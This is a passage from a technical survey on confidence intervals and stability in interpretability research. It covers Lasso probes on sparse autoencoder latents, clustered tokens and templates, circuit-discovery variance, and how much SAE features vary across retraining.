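None of the four gives an interval for a latent's own weight.

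Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE latents make better probes than raw activations. They collected 113 binary classification datasets and ran the texts through Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on up to 1,024 examples per dataset and tested them on an average of 1,945. They compared the SAE probes with five methods on raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. They measured AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

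Picking the best of many probes by test score would have favoured whichever group had more entries. The study therefore used validation data to pick one method per dataset, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the test AUC of the two picks. With plentiful, balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average AUC. Including them also brought no average improvement when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes did no better with wrong labels and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

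The apparent advantage of SAE probes depended on how they pooled over tokens. SAE probes that used each latent's maximum over all tokens beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of 60 datasets, compared with 2.2% for last-token SAE probes. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the baselines pool too, using learned token weights, the share fell to 8.7%. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) also found that SAE probes performed poorly on artificial activations with known features, so the result is probably not peculiar to these datasets. The intervals in Kantamneni and colleagues' study describe an average over datasets, and would be just as narrow if every probe used different latents when refitted.

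Movva and colleagues use probes to find what distinguishes texts with different outcomes, such as headlines that get more or fewer clicks. They train an SAE on text embeddings, which represent each text by one vector, and use the Lasso to select 20 latents. GPT-4o then writes a description of each latent, such as "asks a question directly to the reader". A smaller model marks which held-out texts fit each description, and the researchers test the 20 descriptions together in an unpenalised regression.

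After correction for 20 tests, 45 of 60 descriptions were significant across three datasets, compared with at most 24 for the other methods. These tests concern coefficients and use texts that were not used in the selection. But the features tested are descriptions of the latents, which can differ greatly from the latents themselves. For one latent in restaurant reviews, a description about billing and refunds explained 10% of the variance in ratings, while another description of the same latent explained 0.3%. A test may therefore fail because the description is bad, even if the latent is useful.

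Feldman and colleagues look for latents related to qualities such as the civility of public comments, so they can generate texts that vary in those qualities. They note that L1 weights are biased and sensitive to the number of features, so they rank latents by their median position across several fits. The bias alone would do little harm to a ranking. In linear regression with uncorrelated, standardised features, the Lasso shrinks every nonzero weight by the same amount, which preserves the order of those that remain nonzero. Correlation between latents is a better reason to use the median, because a latent's weight can change a lot when a near-duplicate enters the regression.

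They describe fits that differ in how many latents pass the filter, and do not mention resampling the texts. A stable position therefore means that the ranking does not depend much on the filter, but it doesn't show whether new comments would produce the same ranking. The fits also overlap heavily, since the 16 latents that pass the strictest filter are candidates in all of them.

Shen turns the probe into written evidence for a language model that predicts, for example, whether a trial will end early. The probe for that task keeps 162 concepts, and the probes for three other tasks keep between 155 and 222. To predict whether a trial will be large, a task with only 1,129 training trials, Shen keeps the 40 largest weights and refits them with a squared penalty.

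The evidence raised the language model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) by 9.6 to 12.0 percentage points across five tasks. For early endings, the gain was 10.1 points, with a 95% bootstrap interval from 3.6 to 16.9. Even these intervals don't account for Shen's choice of the best way to present the evidence for each task, which was made on the same 250 test protocols. The average gain is 10.6 points with that choice and 9.1 points with the best single setting for all tasks.

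The language model receives each concept's effect, which is the outcome rate among trials with the concept minus the overall rate. Shen estimates the effects on one half of the training trials and ranks the concepts for display on the other half. This prevents the ranking from exaggerating the effects, but the Lasso had already used both halves to select the concepts.

The remaining exaggeration can be large for rare concepts. Considered alone, a concept that appears in 5% of trials and has no effect has about a 2% chance of getting a nonzero weight. If it gets one, its expected estimated effect in either half is about 8 percentage points, which would appear in Shen's evidence as trials ending one way "modestly more often". Fitting the Lasso only on the half used for ranking would remove this exaggeration from the other half's estimates.

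### Equal accuracy from different weights

An interval for accuracy cannot stand in for an interval on the weights, because very different weights can give almost the same predictions. If the weights of the best-fitting probe change by a small amount $d$, the average log-likelihood per text falls by about

$$\tfrac12\, d^\top L\, d ,$$

where $L$ is again the average information per row. For two standardised features with correlation $\rho$, moving an amount $\delta$ of weight from one to the other makes this loss proportional to $(1-\rho)\delta^2$. It is close to zero for near-duplicates, however large the change in each weight.

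For example, suppose the log-odds of a label are twice feature A, and feature B has a correlation of 0.99 with A. If the features are normally distributed, a probe with a weight of 2 on A and 0 on B is right on 77.8% of texts. A probe with those weights swapped is right on 77.4%, and the two probes disagree on only 4.5% of texts. With 1,000 test texts, each accuracy has a standard error of 1.3 points. The 0.4-point difference between the probes, measured on the same texts, has a standard error of 0.7 points, so a researcher could not reliably tell which probe had the right weights.

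In a more extreme case from Shen's results, two probes for early endings had no features in common. The probe on 162 random directions in the network's activations had a balanced accuracy of 62.9%, and the probe on SAE concepts had 64.8%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.2 to 4.9 points.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared an ordinary probe, a probe on 128 latents and a single latent on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the dataset's labels. The two probes and the single latent had about the same accuracy when judged against the models' labels, but on the sentences whose original label was apparently wrong, the single latent did best and the ordinary probe did much worse.

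### What a selection frequency means

Many researchers refit the Lasso on resampled data and count how often it selects each feature. Bach's Bolasso keeps only the features selected in every refit, and a softer version keeps those selected in at least 90% of refits. The strict rule's result depends on the number of refits. For example, a feature with a 99% chance of being selected in each refit has a 28% chance of being selected in all of 128 refits.

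Selection frequency depends on the penalty in a way that confidence does not, so a selection frequency of 90% does not mean 90% confidence. The table shows results for the earlier one-coefficient example when the Lasso is refitted on resampled rows with the same penalty.

| Penalty, in standard errors | Unpenalised estimate that gives a 90% frequency | Chance of reaching it if the true value is 0 | Chance if the true value is 2 |
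|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.18 | 24% | 79% |
| 1 | 2.28 | 2.3% | 39% |
| 2 | 3.28 | 0.1% | 10% |

Nearly a quarter of irrelevant features pass the 90% rule when the penalty is light, and every feature has a frequency of 100% when there is no penalty. The frequency also does not indicate the size of an effect, since with enough rows the Lasso will almost always keep even a feature with a tiny effect if the penalty grows no faster than $\sqrt n$.

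Near-duplicate latents also distort the count. In the earlier example of a concept split over five latents, the Lasso kept each one with probability 0.79, so a typical latent would fail a 90% rule even though the Lasso almost always keeps at least one of the five. A researcher who defined the group beforehand can avoid this by counting how often the Lasso keeps any of its members.

Stability selection, which Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann published in 2010, attaches an error guarantee to selection frequencies. The analyst refits on random halves of the data and keeps features with a frequency of at least $\pi$. If each refit selects $q$ of the $p$ features on average, the expected number of irrelevant features kept is at most

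$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p},$$

provided that irrelevant features are all equally likely to be selected and the method does better than guessing. With $\pi = 0.9$ and 1,600 candidates, a probe that selects 162 per refit could keep up to about 20 irrelevant ones. A heavier penalty that selects 40 lowers the bound to 1.25. The guarantee concerns the list as a whole and gives no interval for any coefficient.

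A latent can also have a high frequency for an unwanted reason. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) gives the example of talk about national parks, which predicts a politician's party because public land is unevenly spread across the states, though the issue is not inherently partisan. Every resample contains the same imbalance, so refitting cannot reveal it. Xu and colleagues subtract the average of each latent and of the outcome within groups such as policy areas, then run the Lasso on what is left.

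### Choosing on one part of the data and testing on another

Data splitting gives valid intervals after almost any search. The researcher uses one part of the texts to try pooling rules, filters and penalties, and to choose a short list of latents. An unpenalised regression on the other part gives ordinary intervals, from either the pairs bootstrap or the sandwich formula. Those methods work in settings close to this one, with 16 latents, several hundred fresh texts and no penalty to create a kink at zero. If the 16 latents came from the search through 16,384 irrelevant ones, only one or two of the 90% intervals would exclude zero on average.

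The guarantee depends on keeping the parts of the data separate. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge a slight leak, because they used test performance to choose the SAEs and the number of latents in most of their experiments. Movva and colleagues put all excerpts from one congressional speech in the same part, so that no test excerpt came from a speech used to select the latents.

The main drawback of splitting the texts is lower precision. Standard errors from half the texts are 1.41 times as large as those from all of them, and the selection also has less data to work with. For example, if a feature's effect is 2.5 standard errors in the full data and the penalty is one standard error in the selection half, the Lasso selects the feature with probability 0.78. The 90% interval from the other half excludes zero with probability 0.55, so the researcher finds the effect in 43% of studies.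 A researcher who named the feature in advance and used all the texts would find it in 80%.

A different random split can also select different latents, which changes the coefficients being estimated. The guarantee no longer holds if a researcher tries several splits and reports the best one.

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) avoids selection by estimating a simpler quantity for every latent. In an experiment with open-ended questions, this quantity is the difference between the treated and untreated groups in how often the latent appears. Carlson computes intervals for all roughly 10,000 differences together, using a few hundred answers and a bootstrap suited to many averages at once. A difference between averages has no kink at zero, and dropping one latent from the analysis does not change the quantity being estimated for another. But the differences don't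 adjust for other latents, so if the treatment affects one concept, all of its near-duplicates will show an effect too.

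## Tokens and prompts that are not independent observations

The bootstraps described so far treat each row as a separate draw from a population. Ablation masks meet this condition because the researcher draws them at random, but the rows for a probe usually come in groups:

- Tokens from one text share a topic and an author, and the network computes each token's activations partly from the tokens before it.
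- Prompts built from one template have most of their words in common.
- Paired prompts, such as "The book on the table" and "The books on the table", differ in a single word.
- Synthetic texts from one generator share its habits of style and subject.

Statisticians call a group of related rows a cluster. Rows in the same cluster contain some of the same information, so treating them as independent usually makes confidence intervals too narrow.

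### How much information the rows carry

Suppose an analyst averages some quantity over $T$ texts with $m$ tokens each. The quantity has variance $\sigma^2$, and two tokens from the same text have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{Tm}\,\big\{1+(m-1)\rho\big\}.$$

The first part is the usual formula for $Tm$ independent rows. The factor in braces is larger than 1 when $\rho$ is positive, because each token is correlated with the $m-1$ others in its text. With 200 texts of 50 tokens and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is $1 + 49 \times 0.3 = 15.7$, so the 10,000 rows carry as much information as about 640 independent ones. The true standard error is about four times the naive one ($\sqrt{15.7} \approx 4$), so a naive 90% interval covers its target only 32% of the time.

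| Texts | Tokens per text | Rows | Variance factor | Equivalent independent rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 15.7 | 637 |
| 200 | 500 | 100,000 | 150.7 | 664 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 10,000 | 2.2 | 4,545 |

If the correlation between tokens in the same text is 0.3, 200 texts provide no more information than $200/0.3 = 667$ independent rows, however long the texts are. Even a weak correlation matters when texts are long. With 500 tokens per text and a correlation of 0.01, the variance is still about 6 times what it would be if the tokens were independent.

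For a regression coefficient, the factor also depends on how the feature varies within texts. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, explain that what matters is the correlation of the scores, where a row's score is its feature value times its error. If the feature and the error are independent of each other, with within-text correlations $\rho_x$ and $\rho_e$, the factor for least squares with one feature is

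$$1+(m-1)\,\rho_x\,\rho_e .$$

In the example with 50 tokens and $\rho_e = 0.3$, a feature that is constant within each text has a factor of 15.7. A latent for punctuation, which switches on and off within every text, might have $\rho_x = 0.02$ and a factor of only 1.3. The same naive analysis can therefore give nearly correct intervals for one latent and intervals four times too narrow for another. If every token has the label of its whole text and the probe predicts poorly, the errors within a text are almost identical, so $\rho_e$ is close to 1 and the factor depends mainly on the feature.

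When prompts come in pairs with opposite labels, naive intervals, which treat the prompts as independent, can be too narrow or too wide. Suppose a probe predicts whether the subject is singular or plural, and a feature equals 1 for one prompt in each pair and −1 for the other. If the feature has no real effect, the two errors are also opposite, so the two scores are equal. Each pair then counts as one observation, and naive intervals are too narrow by a factor of 1.41. If a feature has the same value in both prompts, the scores cancel and naive intervals are too wide.

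### Clustered errors in model evaluations

Researchers who test language models on sets of questions face the same problem. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends standard errors that allow for correlation between questions about the same passage or between translations of the same question, and compares them with naive standard errors on real results from Anthropic's models. The last column below is the correlation that would produce each ratio if all groups were the same size.

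| Evaluation | Questions | Groups | Clustered error relative to naive | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

A correlation of 0.3 is therefore realistic for model outputs, although a probe's errors could have a higher or lower one. Miller notes that grouped questions also invalidate an ordinary bootstrap, and advises researchers to report the number of groups as well as the number of questions.

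*evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that does these calculations for clustered and paired comparisons of models. It argues that the statistical methods already existed but evaluators lacked a standard implementation. The paper attributes Miller's threefold difference to repeated answers to the same question, but Miller found it for different questions about the same passage.

### One weight per text

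The perturbation bootstrap gives each row its own random weight, and this is why it misses the correlation. For logistic regression, the score of row $i$ is $s_i = (y_i-\tilde\mu_i)\,x_i$. The refits vary because of the sum $\sum_i (G_i-1)s_i$. With independent weights of variance 1, its variance is

$$\sum_i s_i s_i^\top .$$

This contains each row's score multiplied by itself, but no products of scores from two different tokens. The true variance includes those products, and a text with 50 tokens has 2,450 of them. If all the rows of text $t$ get the same weight, the variance becomes

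$$\sum_{t} \Big(\sum_{i \in t} s_i\Big)\Big(\sum_{i \in t} s_i\Big)^{\!\top},$$

which includes every product within a text. The repair therefore changes a single step of the perturbation bootstrap: the analyst draws one random weight for each text, with mean 1 and variance 1, and applies it to all of that text's rows. The linear correction and the construction of the intervals stay the same.

The equivalent fix for the pairs bootstrap is to resample whole texts, as in the earlier procedure for probes. The Pearson residual bootstrap is harder to fix because it moves residuals between texts, which destroys the within-text correlation it should reproduce.

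When rows are dependent, the penalty and the cutoff also remove fewer irrelevant features. Take the one-coefficient example with 10,000 rows, a naive standard error of 0.01 and a penalty of one naive standard error. With a variance factor of 15.7, the Lasso sets an irrelevant coefficient to zero in only 20% of studies, compared with 68% if the rows are independent. About 16% of irrelevant features pass the cutoff $n^{-1/3}$, which is 0.046, whereas almost none would with independent rows. Using the number of texts for $n$ raises the cutoff to 0.17, which removes nearly all irrelevant features but also removes more weak effects. Cross-validation should also keep all the tokens of a text in one fold, for the same reason as with duplicate texts in a resample.

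Choudhury and Das prove their results for the thresholded Lasso with independent responses. Using one weight per text extends their method, and no published theorem appears to cover this extension. It should work when the number of features is fixed and the number of small texts grows, because the new weights reproduce the variance of the summed scores. This is the same heuristic argument as for a linear Lasso with a wrong model, and the problem of weak coefficients remains.

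Econometricians have proved related results for linear models:

- *Inference in High Dimensional Panel Models with an Application to Gun Control* (2014) gives error bounds for a Lasso with repeated observations of the same individuals. The bounds depend on an index that runs from 1, when an individual's observations repeat one another completely, up to the number of observations.
- *The Factor-Lasso and K-Step Bootstrap Approach for Inference in High-Dimensional Economic Applications* (2016) approximately solves a clustered Lasso again in each bootstrap draw.
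- *Lasso under Multi-way Clustering* (2019) develops inference after selection for rows that belong to several overlapping groups, as when prompts share a template with some prompts and a set of names with others.

None of these uses the thresholded Lasso. The Lasso may also converge more slowly when groups overlap, according to *Inference in High-Dimensional Panel Models* (2025), which adds a bias correction for this reason.

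A researcher can avoid the gap in the theory by pooling each text into one row. If the texts are independent, the rows meet the original theorems' independence condition, but the coefficients describe texts instead of tokens. The researcher can also choose a few latents on separate texts and fit an unpenalised logistic regression to all the tokens. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives a sandwich formula for this case that sums the scores within each text before squaring them. MacKinnon and colleagues caution that little is known about how well such formulas perform for nonlinear models in finite samples.

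### When there are few templates

The researcher also has to choose the clusters. In a study of subject–verb agreement, sentences could be clustered by shared noun, template or generator. MacKinnon and colleagues report that clustering too narrowly leads to serious false positives, while clustering too broadly wastes information and may leave too few clusters. One of their rules of thumb is to compare the candidate groupings and use the one that gives the largest standard error.

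Templates are often the hardest case because there are so few of them. In indirect object identification, a common test of language models, the model has to supply the missing name in sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to". A recent version of the dataset has 14 templates. If 10,000 prompts came equally from those 14, and prompts from the same template had a correlation of 0.3, they would provide about as much information as 47 independent prompts. The 14 templates are seven wordings, each with the names in two orders, so there may be fewer than 14 independent groups.

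Drawing one weight per template does not fully solve this, because a few templates give a poor estimate of how much templates vary. Even if the template averages are independent, normal and based on equally many prompts, a nominal 90% interval of 1.645 bootstrap standard errors either side of an average covers the target only about 78% of the time with 5 templates, 85% with 10 and 89% with 40. Using the usual small-sample correction to the variance and a $t$ distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of templates minus one corrects the coverage in this ideal case, but not in less regular ones.

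MacKinnon and colleagues say that no number of clusters is always enough. Twenty can work in very favourable cases, and 200 can be too few in unfavourable ones. In one simulation they describe, with 201 clusters and half of the data in one of them, nominal 5% tests rejected true hypotheses almost half the time. A corpus with one very long document and many short ones could have this problem. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that a bootstrap with one random sign per cluster can fail even in the limit if the cluster totals have infinite variance.

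The interval is far too narrow for a latent that fires in only one template, because its coefficient fits that template's prompts whatever weight the template has, and so hardly varies between refits. In the analogous case of a policy that affects only one cluster, MacKinnon and colleagues find that standard errors can easily be too small by a factor of five or more. Drawing templates with replacement does not help much, since 35% of resamples from 14 templates would omit the one where the latent fires. *Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025) describes the same difficulty in policy studies.

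A useful check is to refit without each template in turn and see how far the coefficient moves. For least squares, these refits also give a jackknife standard error, which MacKinnon and colleagues find more reliable than the usual clustered formula when clusters are few or unequal. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) likewise finds that the jackknife produces fewer false positives than a bootstrap with random cluster weights in policy studies with few clusters. The jackknife has no corresponding guarantee for a Lasso, whose coefficients can jump to or from zero between refits.

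Another check is to give each text or template a random number, add this number to the regression as a feature, and record whether the interval for its coefficient excludes zero. Over many repetitions, a valid 90% interval should exclude zero about 10% of the time. In the example with 200 texts, the naive interval would exclude zero 68% of the time.

A result can still hold after accounting for the small number of groups. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked* (2026) groups its data by 22 tasks, each with several paraphrases and repeated runs. Replacing the usual clustered calculation with a bootstrap designed for few groups raised the main p-value from 0.0002 to 0.0018, which is still strong evidence. But if all the texts came from one generator, there would be only one cluster, and no resampling method could measure how the coefficient would change with another generator.

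### Circuits found from different prompts

Direct evidence on how interpretability findings change with the prompts comes mostly from circuit discovery. A circuit is a small part of a network that seems to produce a particular behaviour, described as a set of edges, or connections between components. The researcher runs the network on pairs of original and altered prompts and estimates, for each edge, how much the output would change if that edge carried its activation from the altered prompt. The researcher then averages these scores over prompts and keeps the edges with the largest averages. Like the Lasso, this method selects a few parts of a network from averages over prompts, but it does not fit a Lasso, so its results do not measure the coverage of Lasso intervals.

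Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested EAP-IG, a gradient-based method for finding circuits, on GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement, and completing a date range with a later year. For each model and task, they drew 100 bootstrap datasets of prompt pairs and found a circuit from each. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. They measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either.

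The published averages are not directly comparable because the paraphrasing test left out subject–verb agreement. The last column below averages only the five task–model combinations that have detailed results for all three tests.

| Change to the prompts | Published average overlap | Average for the same five combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.75 |
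| Paraphrasing | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that individual edges are sensitive to the sample, while the general mechanism may be more robust to changes in wording. The gap in overlap between the two tests is surprisingly large, however, because two bootstrap datasets should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size if the prompts are independent. The circuits' accuracy also differed greatly between the tests. For Llama 3.2 on indirect objects, the circuit's answer differed from the full model's on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap test but only 15% in the new-dataset test. The datasets may therefore have differed in size or content, so the lower overlap cannot be attributed to resampling alone.

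They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 in at least 100 resamples. Of the eight combinations of model and task with detailed bootstrap results, only GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement passes, with an overlap of 1.00, and its circuit has a single edge. Their bootstrap draws prompt pairs individually, so nearly every resample contains the same templates in similar proportions. A high overlap therefore would not show that the circuit also applies to a new template.

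Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) study the templates directly in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They separate three sources of variation: new prompts from the same distribution (resampling variance), new wordings of the same task (rephrasing variance), and differences in how well a circuit reproduces the model on individual prompts (sample-wise variance).

To measure resampling variance, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task and compared the resulting circuits, treating each template separately. They tested two sizes each of GPT-2 and Pythia. Part of the instability came from EAP-IG itself, which estimates an edge's effect in small steps between the altered and original prompts and weights every step equally. Wu and colleagues instead weight each step by how far the activation moves. Their circuits overlapped at least as much as those from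 EAP-IG, and often more.

The rephrasing results are more troubling. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts with different templates and found a circuit for each prompt. For GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. In one example, they applied the circuit from a prompt beginning "The senators like to watch television shows and" to one beginning "The teachers the parent". The probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones was 0.12 in the full model but −0.22 with the circuit, which means the circuit gave the wrong forms higher probability.

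Wu and colleagues also tested models trained to have mostly zero weights, in case these used one circuit for all templates. On a task about matching quotation marks in code, the average overlap between templates was 0.21 to 0.34 in these models, compared with about 0.37 in ordinary ones. The researchers conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase the task in endless ways.

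These results can be reconciled with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing, because Wu and colleagues compare circuits from single prompts, whereas Méloux and colleagues compare circuits averaged over whole datasets. Two datasets with similar mixtures of templates can have similar average circuits even though the templates use different circuits. A probe's coefficient could likewise be stable for one mixture of templates but different for another.

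Wu and colleagues consider the sample-wise variance largely benign. They score a circuit on one prompt by its unfaithfulness,

$$U = \left|\,1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{full}}}\,\right| ,$$

where $Q$ is the change in output when the altered prompt is replaced by the original. Suppose the full model's change is 0.50 and the circuit's is 0.45. The unfaithfulness is then 0.1. If the changes are 0.01 and 0.06, the gap is the same size but the unfaithfulness is 5. In their data, the extreme scores came mostly from prompts on which the full model's output barely changed. Even when they found a separate circuit for each prompt, the score could reach 20.

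They therefore recommend summing the changes over all prompts before dividing, so that prompts with almost no effect do not dominate the result. This makes the score more stable, but positive and negative gaps on different prompts can cancel, so a good total does not guarantee that the circuit works on each template.

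## Features and weights that change when training is repeated

A bootstrap of a probe resamples the texts and keeps everything else fixed, including the sparse autoencoder (SAE) whose latents serve as features. But SAE training starts from random weights, and a second run on the same activations can give different latents. Training the network again could also produce different weights. How wide the interval should be therefore depends on which of these steps a replication would repeat.

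### Four versions of a repeated study

Suppose a researcher uses SAE latents to predict whether a text complains about a price. The researcher could repeat the study in at least four ways.

| Version | What changes | What stays the same | How to imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed design | Labels | Texts, SAE, network | Residual or Pearson residual bootstrap |
| New inputs | Texts and labels | SAE, network | Pairs or perturbation bootstrap |
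| Retrained SAE | Texts, labels, SAE | Network | Train several SAEs and resample the texts |
| Retrained network | Everything except the training recipe | Training recipe | Train several networks, each with its own SAE |

The fixed-design bootstrap rarely suits a probe because it keeps the same texts, and their labels would vary only if annotators disagreed or made mistakes.

A perturbation bootstrap of the probe estimates how much the results would vary with new inputs, but it treats the SAE as fixed, so every refit uses the same latent values for a given text. This is correct when, for example, a company builds a monitor on one SAE and will use that SAE for every future text. But a claim about how the network represents complaints should not depend on which of several equally good SAEs the researcher trained.

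The usual distinction between fixed and random designs leaves out the variation that comes from training the SAE. A latent's value is a learned feature, because it depends on both the text and an SAE fitted to other data. Reweighting the probe's texts cannot reproduce the variation from SAE training, since every refit of the probe uses the same SAE.

### How many latents recur

Researchers usually measure this variation by changing only the seed, the number that determines the random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. A latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction.

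To compare the SAEs, they paired the latents one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this separately for encoder and decoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared, and only 30% for an SAE with 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B.

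Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap was lower for larger SAEs and higher after longer training. It was also higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the largest latent values for each token.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. They estimated each latent's recurrence rate as the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a decoder vector with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. The average rate was about 75%, but few latents were near the average. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

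A researcher who wants to report one latent should therefore check how often that latent recurs in other SAEs. A few extra SAEs can reveal a latent that almost never recurs, but they are only weak evidence that a latent nearly always recurs. For example, a latent with a true recurrence rate of 55% would still appear in all five extra SAEs about 5% of the time.

Latents that don't recur when training is repeated often contribute little. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable and unstable latents. They removed four times as many unstable latents because those are active less often, but this still damaged the reconstruction and the network's predictions much less than removing the stable ones.

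The latents at the very top of an importance ranking can be an exception. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked latents by how much the network's predictions worsened without them. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents. The cause is a few extremely large activation values, which put almost all of the variance along one direction. A TopK SAE limits how many latents are active but not how large their values are, so it can build that direction from many different combinations of latents, and the combination differs from run to run.

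When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty on the latent values in GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. Two Gemma models, where the dominant direction is weaker, did not have the problem even without the penalty. The result does not contradict Gerasimov and colleagues, because Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation between importance and recurrence across all latents. The correlation reverses only at the top of the ranking, but that is where researchers look for latents to study.

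In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about consistency and report a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. This score is the average similarity of matched decoder vectors, not the share of latents that recur. If 60% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.575, the score would be 0.80, but 40% of latents would fail the 0.7 test.

Song and colleagues also give conditions under which the decoder vectors are unique, apart from their order and scale. Every activation vector must be an exact combination of at most $k$ latents, different combinations must give different vectors, and the data must include a particular set of

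$$k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

combinations, where $d$ is the number of latents. With 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time, this is about $10^{363}$. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. In a synthetic test with 16 true features and three active at a time, the formula gives 940,800, but 50,000 data points were enough for a TopK SAE to recover the features with an average similarity of 0.97. The theorem shows that unique features are possible, but says little about whether an SAE on a real language model has found them.

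Changing the training data adds to the variation from the seed. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on smaller samples of activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. Under a strict matching rule, 2% of latents matched at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. Yet reconstruction quality and the accuracy of single-latent probes were already close to those of the SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that another run would learn the same latents.

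### What a coefficient refers to after retraining

Suppose a probe gives latent 4,012 a coefficient of 0.5. The number 4,012 is only the latent's position in a list, and reordering the latents, along with their encoder and decoder vectors, gives an SAE that computes the same function. Retraining the SAE will usually put an unrelated latent at that position. If repeating the study includes retraining, "the coefficient of latent 4,012" is therefore not a fixed quantity that a confidence interval can estimate.

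Matching latents across training runs can supply a target, but only for latents that have a counterpart. One-to-one matching gives every latent a partner, even if the match is poor. Ghosh and colleagues point out that two latents may not be very similar even when their encoder and decoder vectors lead to the same match. Researchers therefore add a minimum similarity. A cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 is far above chance in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, where the best of 16,384 random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.14 to a given vector. But it still allows matched vectors to be about 46 degrees apart.

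If a latent recurs in 60% of runs, the researcher can define the target as its average coefficient in those runs and report the 60% separately. Recording a zero whenever the latent is missing would mix how often it appears with how large its coefficient is. For example, a latent with a coefficient of 0.5 in 60% of runs would average 0.3, a value that no run produces.

A perfectly matched latent can still get a different coefficient if only one of the SAEs also has a near-duplicate of it. Matching is more reliable when the probe uses a few latents and each has a close counterpart.

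A researcher can compare some quantities across retrained SAEs without matching their features. These include the probability that each SAE's probe assigns to a given text, the probe's accuracy, and how much its log-odds change when someone adds a complaint about the price to a text.

The researcher can also identify a latent by a rule instead of a number, such as "the latent that best separates complaints from other texts in a separate labelled sample". Each run then has a latent that fits the rule, even if its decoder vector varies. Another option is to study groups of latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different runs span similar subspaces, dividing up much the same set of directions in different ways. The researcher could project the activations onto such a subspace and measure how well the projections predict the label.

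Quantities that require no matching between SAEs still vary between runs. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report substantial noise in the scores of a standard SAE benchmark. But these quantities vary around a defined target, so the researcher can estimate the variation.

Repeating training cannot settle every disagreement between runs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error, which includes variation across seeds, from non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations fit equally well. If two sets of latents describe the activations equally well, training a hundred SAEs will show how often each set appears, but not which one the network uses or whether that question has an answer.

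### Adding the variation between SAEs

Take the change in log-odds from adding a price complaint, and suppose that one SAE gives an estimate of 0.50. A bootstrap over texts gives a standard deviation of 0.05. The researcher then trains more SAEs with different seeds and finds that the estimate varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.20. (These numbers are invented.) If the two sources are independent, the total standard deviation is

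$$\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.20^2} = 0.206 .$$

The 90% interval from one SAE runs from 0.42 to 0.58. For a claim about the network, the target is the average over possible SAEs, and the interval should run from 0.16 to 0.84. The first interval is about four times too narrow and would cover that average in only 31% of repeated studies.

Collecting more texts hardly helps, but averaging over SAEs does:

| Texts | SAEs | Standard deviation of the average |
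|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.206 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.200 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.081 |
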